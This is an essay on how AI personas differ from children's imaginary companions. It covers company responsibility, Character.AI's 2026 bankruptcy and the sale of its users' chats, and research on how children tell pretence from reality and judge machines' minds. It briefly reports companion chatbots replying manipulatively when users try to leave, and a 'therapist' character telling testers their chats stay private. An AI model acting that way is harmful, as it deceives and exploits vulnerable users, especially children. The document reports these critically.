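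Voinea and colleagues argue that creators' responsibility does not shrink from novels to games to chatbots, even though their control over the content does. They hold people responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. A chatbot company can do both, because it has records of what users say and can change its software when a pattern of harm appears, whereas Goethe could do little of either once his book was out. Companies also make the fiction harder to keep separate from ordinary life, because their chats look like text messages from real people and have nothing like a chapter heading or a game's loading screen.

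The argument is convincing for kinds of harm that a company can predict, such as a character encouraging a user who talks about suicide. It is weaker for any single conversation, and Voinea and colleagues accept that some risks are unpredictable and that monitoring software often misreads sarcasm and idiom. Their paper is also philosophical, so it doesn't estimate how often chatbots harm anyone. It is useful for the comparison with imaginary companions mainly because it shows that a company can have great power over a persona without writing its lines.

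### Why outside authorship alone isn't the harm

In five of the table's seven rows, someone or something other than the child produces the character's words. Two of the five are playmates and storybooks, which hardly anyone would want to keep from children. If hearing a character's words from an outside source were harmful in itself, both would be harmful too.

A puppet voiced by a parent is more like an AI persona than a book or a playmate is, since a book cannot respond to the child and a playmate is only another child. A father who voices a puppet crocodile improvises his lines in response to what his daughter says, knows far more than she does and may have aims of his own, such as getting her to brush her teeth. Puppet play may give her less practice at inventing a character than an invisible friend would, but that is a missing benefit rather than a harm, and she can get the practice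 at other times. Any harm from an AI persona must therefore come from something the father's puppet lacks.

The comparison leaves four candidates, one of which is commercial goals. Publishers also want money, but they usually get paid before the child opens the book, and the story can't adjust to hold a particular reader's attention. A company that earns more the longer a child keeps talking has a reason to make the persona hard to leave, and some companion chatbots reply manipulatively when users try to go. The incentive is weaker if a parent pays once for a toy and the company earns nothing from further use.

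The company that runs an AI persona can also keep records of a child's conversations without the child realizing it. A playmate remembers secrets too and may repeat them, but children can learn this from experience, and a playmate doesn't keep a searchable copy of every conversation. Character.AI stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). A character can mislead a child about this. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" character that two consumer groups tested on the service: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

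An imaginary companion, like an AI persona, is available at any hour. But a child who invents both sides of a conversation has to keep thinking of things to say and will probably stop when tired or bored, whereas a language model can go on producing replies indefinitely. Character.AI's legal filings put use at about two hours a day, and the service had about 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026).

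Finally, there may be no human in the conversation who knows the child. The father with the crocodile can notice that his daughter goes quiet whenever school comes up, put the puppet down and ask her about it. A novelist doesn't know the reader either, but a novel doesn't reply to what the reader confides. An AI persona may reply to a child's most serious worry without any adult learning of the conversation.

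These four features come from how a company designs and sells a product, and character play can exist without them. A toy that speaks as a dragon could avoid most of the problems if it kept no recordings, was sold for a single payment and worked only with a parent in the room. A homework assistant with no name or personality could have all four features. Whether an AI product plays a character is therefore a rather poor test of whether it is safe for a child.

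These features also can't all be fixed independently. A company that deletes every conversation immediately protects the child's privacy, but it can't notice when a child who mentioned self-harm on Monday mentions it again on Thursday. Voinea and colleagues argue that monitoring makes companies responsible, and monitoring requires that someone be able to look at what children say. But the records a company keeps, partly for safety, can outlast the company.

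### How companions end

Most imaginary companions disappear during childhood. Some last only briefly. Taylor and Mottweiler met children who frequently replaced theirs and others who kept the same ones for years. In the British survey by Pearson and colleagues, far fewer ten-year-olds than six-year-olds reported a current companion. Researchers know little about what happens to the companions after that. A few survive in some form. Five of the 50 writers Taylor, Hodges and Kohányi interviewed said they still had theirs, and the painter Frida Kahlo wrote in her diary as an adult about her attachment to a childhood imaginary friend.

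An invented companion can end without anyone deciding to end it, and the person who invented it can return to it decades later. The conversations usually exist only in that person's memory, so nobody else inherits them.

An AI persona can end because a company runs out of money. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It filed under Chapter 11, which lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or sells its assets. KQED reports that the chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, the difficulty of making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits. Families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to their children's suicides and self-harm.

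Disney offered $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology, but not the users' chats, which left the chats available to another buyer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on whether the company could sell the chats. Thirty-nine states and Washington, D.C., made the same request. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

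In mid-November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as an opening bidder for the app and its data, with an offer of $10 million in cash. The bidder had existed for one day, and Character.AI tried to keep its backer secret.

Forty-two attorneys general, the chief legal officers of 41 states and Washington, D.C., asked the court to reject the terms while the backer was still anonymous. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their objections. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. In some chats, users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists and physicians. The company had linked each chat to the user's profile, internet address and, if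 it had flagged the user, a risk score. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete a user's data on request, and could sell the records again. Yet Character.AI had told users in that policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

The judge later approved the opening bid on condition that Character.AI name the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

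The company held the auction on 1 December and published the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It plans to transfer users' information so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Under the announced terms, however, Smirks and Pangs will not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data.

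As of 5 December the sale was not final. The court was due to consider it on 7 and 8 December, with states still objecting, and the company hoped to complete it around the end of the month.

Excluding minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands and greatly improves on the terms they had challenged, but it may not cover every child's conversations. A 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 when signing up is recorded as an adult unless the company has detected the lie. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and is now 19 may also have an adult account, and the states had asked the court to protect chats that users created as minors, whatever their age now. The announcement also contains no promise to delete the excluded records.

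For adults, the characters should continue under an owner who can rewrite them. For users under 18, the exclusion that protects their chats also keeps their characters and histories from moving to the new service. Many of these users had already lost their characters in practice, because Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors in 2025.

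## How well children tell pretence from reality

The effect of a character on a child depends partly on what the child thinks it is. Psychologists call the relevant skill the fantasy–reality distinction, but their experiments measure at least three abilities under that name: knowing that you are pretending while you do it, judging whether a being someone else describes exists, and keeping your feelings in line with that judgement. A four-year-old may know that she is pretending during a game, but still wrongly believe in mermaids and be afraid of a monster she has just made up.

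In 1929 Jean Piaget claimed that children do not firmly grasp the distinction between pretence and reality until about the age of 12. Woolley and Ghossainy (2013) reviewed the research since then in *Revisiting the Fantasy–Reality Distinction* and concluded that children have much of this skill by age three, although they still make some striking mistakes after that.

### Knowing that one is pretending

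Harris writes in *Children's Imagination* that most children have started to pretend by their second birthday. The psychologist Jacqueline Woolley told Visotzky (2026), in *Why the Wild Things Are*, that the contrast between "real" and "pretend" is also one of the first that children draw in ordinary speech, often at two.

One standard test uses drawings of two boys, one who has a cookie and one who is pretending to have one. The child says which boy can eat his cookie, share it with a friend or save it for tomorrow. Four-year-olds got 86% of these questions right in an early study. In the 1993 study by Taylor and colleagues, the children got 64% right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

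Telling pretence from reality is a practical skill that doesn't require much understanding of what pretending is. *The Influence of Fantasy on Children's Understanding of Pretense* (Lillard and Sobel, 1998) describes a task in which four-year-olds sorted activities by whether they needed a mind or a body. The children put thinking about a teacher in the box for the mind, but they put pretending to be a rabbit in the box for the body, along with getting wet in the rain.

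Imaginary companions are a harder test than a drawing of a cookie, because they can last for years and children care about them. Taylor and Mottweiler searched their interviews with 86 children who had invisible friends for any sign that a child thought the friend was real. They found none in 83 cases. One child seemed to think the friend was real, and two were unclear about it, with remarks such as "Sometimes he turns real". In about 40% of the team's interviews, children said, without being asked, that the friend was pretend. When an interviewer asked one four-year-old how she had met her friend, she replied, "Her is a fake animal."

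### How far to trust the interviews

Of the 86 children in the sample, 83 showed no confusion, which isn't quite the same as showing that they understood. With a sample of that size, the true share of confused children could be as high as one in ten.

The wording of the interview may also have excluded children who believed their companions were real. Taylor's interviewers asked children whether they had a "pretend friend", and in the 1993 version they first explained that pretend friends are make-believe. A child who thought the friend was real would have good reason to answer no. The youngest child in that study answered no, but a parent had already mentioned a companion called Bla-Bla. When the interviewer asked about Bla-Bla by name, the child said at once, "Bla-Bla is my friend."

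The word "real" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that something exists or that it is genuine. A five-year-old told Taylor and Mottweiler that her companion was "really not real, just a funny play bear". She may have meant only that it was a toy and not a live bear. Woolley tries to avoid this ambiguity by naming the alternative, as in asking whether something is real or a dream.

Interviews can also make children seem more confused than they are. In 1993 Taylor and colleagues had 12 four-year-olds call their imaginary companions on a toy phone and invite them to the laboratory. Another 15 children, who had no companion, did the same with a real friend who was somewhere else. Once the guest had "arrived", the experimenter asked who could see and touch it. Many of the children with companions said that they could. Of the 13 other children who agreed to play along, 10 said that they or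 the experimenter could see or touch the absent friend, and most of them had needed coaxing to pretend at all. These children clearly didn't think the friend was there and were answering within a game that the adult had started, so similar answers about an imaginary companion are not good evidence of delusion. Four of the children with companions said that the companion was pretend while answering yes to some of the questions.

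Young children's answers also change under pressure. In a psychology thesis, Hatton showed children magic tricks and found that repeating a question affected how four- to six-year-olds explained the trick. Taylor and colleagues recommended that someone who has not joined in the pretending ask children what is real.

The finding about the 86 children still looks fairly sound. Children who play along with an adult tend to give answers that sound like belief, yet hardly any of these children seemed to believe their companions were real. Their unprompted remarks are the best evidence, although the interviewers had already introduced the word "pretend". The main gap is cultural, since Taylor's team interviewed mostly white, middle-class American children.

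### Companions and hearing words in noise

In 1993, Taylor and colleagues found no sign that children with imaginary companions were worse than other children at separating fantasy from reality. The two groups did about equally well on the cookie questions. The children also looked at five pictures of impossible events, such as a pig playing the banjo, and said whether each could happen in real life. Children with companions accepted an average of 0.8 of the five, and the other children accepted 1.2, a difference that could easily be chance. With only 12 children in one group and 14 in the other, the study could have detected only a large difference, so children with companions might still be somewhat worse at telling the two apart.

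A different kind of experiment did find a difference between children with and without imaginary companions. In 2007, Charles Fernyhough and colleagues played children ambiguous sounds and asked what they heard. *From Phenomenology to Neurophysiological Understanding of Hallucinations in Children and Adolescents* (Jardri, Bartels-Velthuis and colleagues, 2014) reports that children whose parents confirmed that they had a companion were more likely to hear words. Pearson and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2001.

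The usual explanation is that people use their expectations to make sense of unclear sounds, and that some rely on them more than others. A child who relies on them heavily may find it easier both to imagine a companion's voice and to hear speech in noise. In the face-pattern experiment by Davis and colleagues, participants with a current companion showed better detection, but having had one in childhood made no reliable difference. The effect may therefore last only while a person has a companion, rather than being a permanent trait.

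These results concern perception and don't show that children with companions hold false beliefs. A child who hears "hello" in a burst of static has misheard something, but can still know that her invisible friend is invented. Jardri and colleagues also note that children can often summon a companion at will and usually enjoy its company, whereas hallucinations are involuntary. The disobedient companions that some children describe are exceptions in both respects.

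### The creature in the box

The best-known evidence that young children confuse pretence with reality comes from experiments that Paul Harris and colleagues published in 1991. *Young Children's Judgments about Imaginary Objects* (Tomita, Kosaka and colleagues, 2003) used the same method in Japan. In this version, an experimenter showed a child two empty boxes and asked the child to imagine a monster in one of them. The child said whether the monster was real. Then the experimenter left the room and watched how the child behaved with the boxes.

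In the original experiments, children became apprehensive about a box after imagining a monster in it. Harris and his colleagues took this as a sign that the distinction between pretence and reality can break down when an imagined creature is frightening and the child pictures it somewhere in the room. In 1994 Harris and Carl Johnson proposed a milder explanation, that imagining a monster makes the possibility of one come to mind more easily. The child then checks the box, much as an adult might check the back door after reading about burglaries.

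Golomb and Galasso (1995), in *Make-Believe and Reality*, tested the idea of a breakdown in two experiments and found no support for it. In the first, they closely repeated the procedure with 19 four-year-olds. In the second, they randomly assigned 75 three- and four-year-olds to imagine a creature that was either nice or nasty, and that either the child or the adult had invented. They argued that children who kept away from the box were still playing, because the adult had started a game about a monster and left the room without ending it.

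People can also be frightened of something they don't believe in. Adults at a horror film may scream and cover their eyes, but they don't run out of the cinema to warn people. Taylor and Mottweiler compare children's strong feelings about their companions to adults' feelings about films and books. According to The New York Sun's *Are Imaginary Companions Good for Children?*, Harris has also compared children absorbed in pretend play to adults absorbed in a novel.

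The comparison shows that fear is not proof of belief. Some children who avoided the box may still have wondered whether the monster was real, and a child left alone with a box has fewer reminders that the monster is fictional than an adult watching a screen. But continued play and fear without belief together explain most of the behaviour, and they fit better with how well children of the same age do on other tests. The breakdown account needs a reason why so few children seem confused about companions, which they also picture in the room and feel strongly about. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the two cases might differ because a companion is the child's own idea, the child has usually known it for a long time, and the feelings it arouses are nearly always pleasant.

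Feelings affect what children say is possible, often by making them doubt it. Woolley and Ghossainy describe an experiment by Samuels and Taylor in which children tended to say that the events in frightening pictures could not happen in real life, even when they could. Carrick and Quas later found the same for pictures of angry events, but children tended to accept happy and neutral events as real even when they were fantastic. If this applies to characters too, a cheerful one may be more likely to mislead a child than a frightening one.

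### Doubting things that exist

Judging whether an unfamiliar being exists is harder for children than keeping track of their own pretend games. They may believe in something that doesn't exist, such as the Tooth Fairy, or doubt something that does. Woolley and Ghossainy argue that researchers and parents have paid far too much attention to mistaken belief and too little to mistaken doubt.

The mistaken doubt is easy to find. Sharon and Woolley (2004), in *Do monsters dream?*, asked young children to sort beings and creatures into real and pretend ones, and allowed them to say they were not sure. These are the percentages of the time that children called knights and dinosaurs real:

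| Age | Knights | Dinosaurs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 33% |
| 4 | 35% | 29% |
| 5 | 59% | 64% |

Some of the missing answers may reflect uncertainty rather than denial, but other experiments also found young children skeptical. When Woolley and Cox read stories to children aged three to five, the children said the main characters were real only about 30% of the time, whether the story was realistic, religious or fantastic. In a study by Shtulman and Carey, four-year-olds judged improbable events, such as a person drinking onion juice, to be possible only 22% of the time. Cook and Sobel found that four- and six-year-olds often dismissed unfamiliar machines, including one that beeps when somebody enters a room.

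Woolley and Ghossainy think that young children rely too heavily on what they already know and don't account for how little they know. One child rejected the galah, a real Australian cockatoo, saying, "I've never heard of them before; I doubt they exist." An adult might also doubt it, but would probably consider that Australia has birds they haven't heard of.

### Santa Claus and the Candy Witch

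According to their parents, 26 of the 27 four-year-olds in the first part of the 1993 study by Taylor and colleagues thought that Santa Claus was very real. Yet several of the same children told the experimenter that their own imaginary companions were pretend. They had been given much better reasons to believe in Santa than in their companions, so their belief in him doesn't show a general inability to tell fantasy from reality.

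Adults tell children that Santa is real, and presents arrive on the promised night. *The child's pantheon* notes that Santa, the Easter Bunny and the Tooth Fairy also require believers to do certain things, such as leaving out milk and cookies. A child who concludes that Santa exists is reasoning sensibly from evidence that their parents faked.

Jacqueline Woolley, Elizabeth Boerger and Arthur Markman tested this explanation in 2004 by inventing a being no child could have heard of. KNKX's *How Real Is The Candy Witch?* (2013) describes the procedure. Shortly before Halloween, a teacher at a childcare centre told the children about the Candy Witch, who visits homes if invited and swaps some of their sweets for a toy. The teacher did not say whether the witch was real or pretend. The children later made Candy Witch puppets. About half of them also overheard their parents telephone the witch,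 and found the next morning that a toy had replaced some of their sweets.

Just after Halloween, 29 of the 44 children, or 66%, said that the Candy Witch was real. The researchers asked 22 of them again almost a year later, and 14 still said so. The younger children, who were mostly three, were no more likely to believe than the four- and five-year-olds. Older children who had received a visit believed most strongly. A visit made no comparable difference to the younger ones, probably because they were less able to infer from a new toy who had brought it. A later study that included children up to seven had similar results.

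The study was small, and the figure from a year later leaves out half the children. But its design makes it hard to attribute the belief to a vivid imagination. The children had not made up the Candy Witch themselves, and the older ones believed in her most firmly when their parents had produced evidence for her.

Evidence can persuade children even when they are doubtful at first. In an experiment by Eugene Subbotsky, most children were sceptical of a table that supposedly brought toy animals to life, until the experimenter moved the animals with a hidden magnet. Adults' word alone persuades children less reliably. In the 1930s the anthropologist Margaret Mead reported that adults on Manus, an island in what is now Papua New Guinea, told boys that each had his own guardian ghost, and that the boys often dismissed the idea. Children still benefit from listening to what adults tell them, because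 that is also how they learn about germs and oxygen.

### Changes from three to ten

Belief in Santa peaks at about four and declines by eight, often because children start to wonder how he could visit so many houses in one night. But belief in an unfamiliar being can rise with age before it falls. Tullos and Woolley named some rare animals and asked children to guess which were real. Among children with a consistent bias, four-year-olds more often called the animals pretend, while six-year-olds more often called them real.

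Children also become better at reading meaning into events, which can lead them to a false belief. Bering and Parker told some children that an invisible Princess Alice would signal if they had chosen the wrong box in a guessing game, and then made a picture fall or the lights flicker. Seven-year-olds took this as a message, but younger children generally did not. A six- or seven-year-old may therefore be easier to deceive than a three-year-old if the deception depends on the child working something out.

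Most nine- to eleven-year-olds in Hatton's research recognised a conjuring trick as a trick, and they were less likely than younger children to change their explanation when an adult kept asking. Mistakes about things remote from children's experience last longer. Corriveau and colleagues (2009) cite an experiment in which children aged 5 to 12 often sorted knights and dinosaurs into the pile of pretend things.

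### Who started the pretence

Few of the 86 children seemed confused about whether their imaginary companions were real. The main reason is probably that the children knew they had invented the companions themselves, so they did not have to weigh evidence to decide.

Children do not have to invent a character themselves to know it is pretend. In Golomb and Galasso's experiments, an adult invented some of the creatures, and this did not confuse the children about what was real, presumably because the adult had openly asked them to pretend. Knowing that someone started a game, and who it was, seems to protect children from this confusion. The children in the Candy Witch study did not know that anyone had started a game, because their teacher never said "let's pretend" and their parents hid their part in the witch's visit.

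No experiment has isolated this factor. The Candy Witch differs from an imaginary companion in other ways, including the physical evidence and the number of trusted adults involved. To test the explanation directly, researchers could introduce the same character, with the same evidence, to two groups of children and tell only one group that it was a game. The explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, a talking toy gives a child less protection against mistaking pretence for reality than an invisible friend does, because its replies come from a source that the child did not invent and cannot see.

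## What children believe a talking machine is

The question "real or pretend?" suits an invisible friend or a dinosaur but not a talking toy, because part of what the toy does is real. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, describe a five-year-old playing with an AI toy called Gremmy when its battery ran out. The toy told him to find a charger, which it really needed, and he began searching the house.

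If the same toy tells him that it missed him while he was at school, it really does say those words too, but they describe something that never happened. The toy's software may have kept notes on what he said yesterday, but in a typical product the language model isn't processing his conversation while he is away, so nothing was thinking about him or missing him.

### Two different mistakes

In an experiment at the University of Denver, children told stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda whose lines came from the language model GPT-4. The researchers introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains. A child could be wrong about the character, believing that this red panda exists, as children believe in Santa Claus. She could also be wrong about the speaker, meaning whatever produces the words, and believe that a person is talking or that the software will be sad when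 she leaves.

A person can tell fiction from reality and still be wrong about whether a machine is sentient. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, knew that the company's language model LaMDA was a computer program but became convinced that it was sentient. Most researchers think he was wrong.

With an imaginary companion, only the first mistake is likely, because the child makes up what the companion says. A four-year-old who calls her invisible friend a fake animal has shown that she understands what it is. If she calls Fluffo a fake animal, she may still think that the machine likes her.

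### How children classify machines

In 2020, Ying Xu and Mark Warschauer asked children aged three to six to describe a Google Assistant they had talked to. Most called it a device, a machine or a phone, and 17% called it a human or a girl. Many put it between the two, with answers such as "like a human but not a human". All the six-year-olds considered it an object, and only three-year-olds took it for a living being.

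Children who know that something is a machine may still be wrong about how it works. *Theory of AI Mind* (Dietz, Outa and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which someone gave different information to two people, or to two smart speakers. Adults understood that the two speakers might share information, because both were connected to the same service. Children aged 3 to 8 treated the speakers like two people, as if each knew only what it had heard. A child who thinks this way could tell a toy a secret without suspecting that it goes anywhere else.

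What children say to machines is harder to interpret. They often ask a voice assistant how old it is or what its favourite colour is. They may believe it has an age and a favourite colour, or they may be testing it or enjoying the silliness of the question. When Kanda and colleagues left a robot with primary school children for two months, the children asked fewer personal questions as time went on. That looks more like fading curiosity than deepening friendship, although the children may just have grown bored with the robot's answers.

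### Thoughts, feelings and moral standing

Philosophers say something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that harming it is wrong even when nobody else minds. Kahn and colleagues (2012) examined whether children think robots have moral standing. Children aged 9, 12 and 15 played with Robovie, a humanoid robot that hidden operators controlled. Before Robovie could take its turn in a game, an experimenter ordered it into a closet, and the robot objected that this was unfair.

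In interviews afterwards, children generally agreed that Robovie deserved fair treatment. Far fewer thought it should be allowed to vote or be paid for its work, or that selling it would be wrong. Many people think of dogs in a similar way, as animals that nobody should mistreat but that people can buy and sell. The children's sympathy therefore doesn't mean they had mistaken Robovie for a person. The 15-year-olds were the least likely to think Robovie had a mind and deserved moral concern.

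Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, compared children's views with adults'. They told 116 children aged 4 to 13 about a boy who pushed and insulted someone called Drew. Depending on the version, Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear. The children then said whether Drew could do things such as remember and plan, and whether he could feel things such as fear and hunger. A separate group of 156 adults answered the same questions. These are the average ratings, from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot"):

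| Drew is | Thinking: children | Thinking: adults | Feeling: children | Feeling: adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boy | 2.26 | 2.49 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| A robot | 2.19 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| A toy bear | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

Children and adults disagreed most about whether a robot can feel. Children also rated the robot as more hurt than adults did (2.40 versus 0.76).

In a further experiment with 148 children aged 5 to 10, older children attributed less thinking and feeling to the robot than younger children did, with a steeper decline for feeling. Older children were also more willing to say that it was okay to mistreat the robot. Children who attributed fewer feelings to a character were more accepting of its mistreatment, which suggests that beliefs about feelings affect moral judgements.

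The younger children may not have meant all of this literally. In the last experiment, 151 children each had four tokens to exchange for a prize or give away, and some gave tokens to a rock. Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge that children may have been playing along, or being generous because an adult was watching, but they do not rule out that the younger ones sincerely believed the robot had a mind. The robot was also a humanoid figure in a picture, and some of the children took part before the pandemic, years before ChatGPT was released.

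*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Denver experiment in which 23 children aged 5 and 6 told stories with Fluffo, a chatbot that used a language model. Each child told stories with only Fluffo, with only a parent, and then with both. A researcher checked each of Fluffo's replies before the children heard it. Afterwards, an interviewer asked the children five yes-or-no questions on each topic about what Fluffo could do. On average, they said yes to 4.4 of the questions about knowing and learning, 4.0 about seeing and hearing, 3.7 about pretending and joking, and 3.6 about emotions. When the questions were about their parents, the averages were all between 4.5 and 5.

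Those scores are high for a chatbot, but the children may have been describing the character instead. In the story, Fluffo is a red panda, and a red panda can be happy. A child who said that Fluffo could be happy may have been right about the character or wrong about the software, and the questions could not distinguish the two. An interviewer could do so by asking first about Fluffo and then about the computer that makes Fluffo talk. The sample was also small, and all the families were white.

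*Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) describes two other recent studies, which found that children attribute some mental abilities to chatbots and not others. In the first, Xu and colleagues had 119 children aged 4 to 8 tell stories with a chatbot, an adult in the room, or an adult they could hear only through a speaker. Children generally thought the chatbot had some ability to think and act, but they credited it with fewer feelings than the adult they could see. The difference was less clear when they could only hear the adult. Children may therefore rely partly on a face and body, which voice products lack, to tell people from machines.

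In the second study, Rosada and Krämer (2026) found that German primary pupils could accept that a chatbot thinks while denying that it feels pain. Most still believed that it wanted to help them, though they were less confident that it could keep a secret. Believing that a chatbot wants to help may matter more in practice than believing that it feels pain, because it gives a child a reason to trust what a company's product tells them.

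Young children also don't respond to every humanlike cue from a machine as they would to the same cue from a person. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, Manzi and colleagues (2026) found that preschoolers inferred what a person liked from where the person looked, but did not do the same with a robot.

Belief that AI has feelings is weaker among teenagers but has not disappeared. Pan, Xu and Ward (2025) surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 for *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*. On a scale from 0 to 10, the teenagers rated AI an average of 4.6 for planning and acting on purpose, and 2.7 for being able to feel. They rated humans 8.4 and 8.7. At least half rated AI's capacity to feel at 1 or below, so a minority with much higher ratings raised the average.

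The ratings of AI did not change between ages 13 and 19. The decline that Reinecke and colleagues found in childhood may therefore level off, although the two studies asked different questions, so their results can't be combined into a single age curve. Teenagers who used AI more also credited it with more thought and feeling. Using AI may encourage this belief, or teenagers who already hold it may find AI more appealing. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues asked about moral standing, so the clearest numbers on it still come from studies of robots.

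### Asking ChatGPT about other people

Children may also consult a machine about other people's thoughts and feelings. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University tested this in a study published in September 2026, which SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes. They gave 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds 21 questions each. For each question, the child chose to ask either a parent, who was on a phone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT, which spoke through an iPad. Only the one the child chose would answer.

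Each kind had seven questions. A score of +7 means the child always chose ChatGPT, and −7 means the child always chose the parent.

| Kind of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as how far away the moon is | +2.23 | +2.09 |
| Other people, such as why someone keeps looking at you in silence | +2.74 | +2.83 |
| The child's own life, such as their first word | −2.60 | −4.26 |

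If each choice counted as one point, children of both ages chose ChatGPT for about five of the seven questions about other people. The difference between how often they chose it for those questions and for factual ones was small enough to be due to chance. The children therefore seem to have treated working out another person's behaviour much like looking up a fact.

Of the children, 82% said that ChatGPT could make mistakes, as did 94% of the eight-year-olds. One six-year-old answered, "Yes, he just lied," treating the error as deliberate. Another child explained the choice between the AI and their mother: "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

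The preference is real but modest, and it may depend on the setting. The children had just spent about five minutes chatting with ChatGPT, which had their names and interests, and some may have wanted another turn. All of them came from one Swedish city. The researchers did not ask why they chose ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the results whether the children thought it understood people. A child who thinks such questions have standard answers could choose ChatGPT without believing it has feelings.

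The preference could still matter outside the laboratory. The meaning of a classmate's silent stare depends on who the classmate is and what happened at lunch. A parent may know these things or can ask. The researchers told ChatGPT not to ask follow-up questions, so in the experiment it could only give a general answer.

### Are chatbots a kind of fiction?

Some philosophers think people can talk to a machine as if it had a mind without believing it does. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Fintan Mallory argues that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning, because nothing intends to communicate by them. Users make believe that the words mean something, and can learn about the real world by doing so. In the same way, someone who says a town lies in the arch of Italy's boot treats Italy as a boot to say where the town really is.

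Paula Sweeney's *A fictional dualism model of social robots* (2021) describes a social robot as a physical device together with a fictional character that people attach to it. They can be fond of the character, as they are of characters in novels, and still regard the device as a tool. On this view, their fondness is no reason to think the device has rights.

This approach makes sense of much of what children do with machines. A child who tucks a talking toy into bed may know that it doesn't sleep. The approach could also explain why children defended Robovie but would not let it vote, since they may have been reacting to Robovie the character.

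But make-believe requires knowing, at least in the background, that one is playing. Someone who runs on stage to stop Desdemona's murder is mistaken, not playing along, and so is a child who thinks a toy will really be lonely tonight. That child may behave just like one who is pretending, so affectionate behaviour alone can't show that children treat chatbots as fiction.

Even adults don't always seem to be pretending when they treat an AI as a person. For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, De Ruiter (2026) interviewed 11 adults who considered an AI companion important in their lives, including eight who were in a romantic relationship with it. They moved between treating the companion as someone who could deserve gratitude or resentment and treating it as an object, especially when something went wrong. Some felt guilty about how they had behaved towards it. Eleven enthusiasts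 can't represent users in general, but these adults don't seem to have consistently believed or consistently pretended that the companion was a person.

A defender of the fiction view can reply that players don't have to keep the pretence in mind at every moment. Readers can be absorbed in a novel and still know it's fiction when asked. A reasonable test, then, may be whether a child can stop playing and say which parts were pretend.

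The age at which children can recognise an AI's pretence depends on the game. A four-year-old who asks an assistant to be a dragon will probably know that the dragon isn't real, because she started the game and most children her age can keep track of their own pretend games. It is harder for her to recognise pretence when a toy says it loves her without any invitation to pretend, because she has to know something about the toy itself.

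Many five- and six-year-olds probably can't reliably separate the fictional parts of a conversation from the rest, given the answers about Fluffo and the robot. The decline that Reinecke and colleagues found between ages 5 and 10 suggests that many children can by the end of primary school. The evidence doesn't establish a single age, because the studies measured beliefs about minds rather than this ability. Some of the teenagers whom Pan and colleagues surveyed might not be able to do it either.

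A single conversation can also mix fiction with fact. If the dragon says it lives in a volcano and then explains how volcanoes work, the child should believe the part about magma but not the part about the dragon's home. The children in Uppsala were not pretending when they asked ChatGPT about the moon. Mallory's account allows for learning facts through make-believe, but a young child has to separate the two with little help from the voice, which sounds equally sincere about both.

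### Whether reminders help

One remedy is for the machine to say "I am an AI" from time to time, and some laws now require companion chatbots to do something similar. Gökçe Şahin, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, proposes explicitly reminding children that they are talking to a "tool", but also cites Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) for a contrary view.

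The studies of children's beliefs give only indirect evidence on whether such a reminder would work. Kim and colleagues introduced Fluffo to every child in the same way, and all the children in Uppsala knew they were choosing between a parent and an AI. A good test would give the reminder to some children and not to others, but neither experiment did this. Shah and Murphy-Reuter say that evidence is still lacking even on the more basic question of how children interpret their interactions with AI.

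Indirect evidence suggests that just labeling a speaker as an AI may do little to change what young children believe about it. Reinecke and colleagues told children that Drew was a robot, and many still thought he could be afraid or hungry. Hearing "I am an AI" corrects a child who thinks a person is talking, but it doesn't help a child who already knows the speaker is an AI and thinks AIs have feelings. A more specific statement, such as "I don't think about you when you're away", might correct that belief, though a young child could also find it hurtful.

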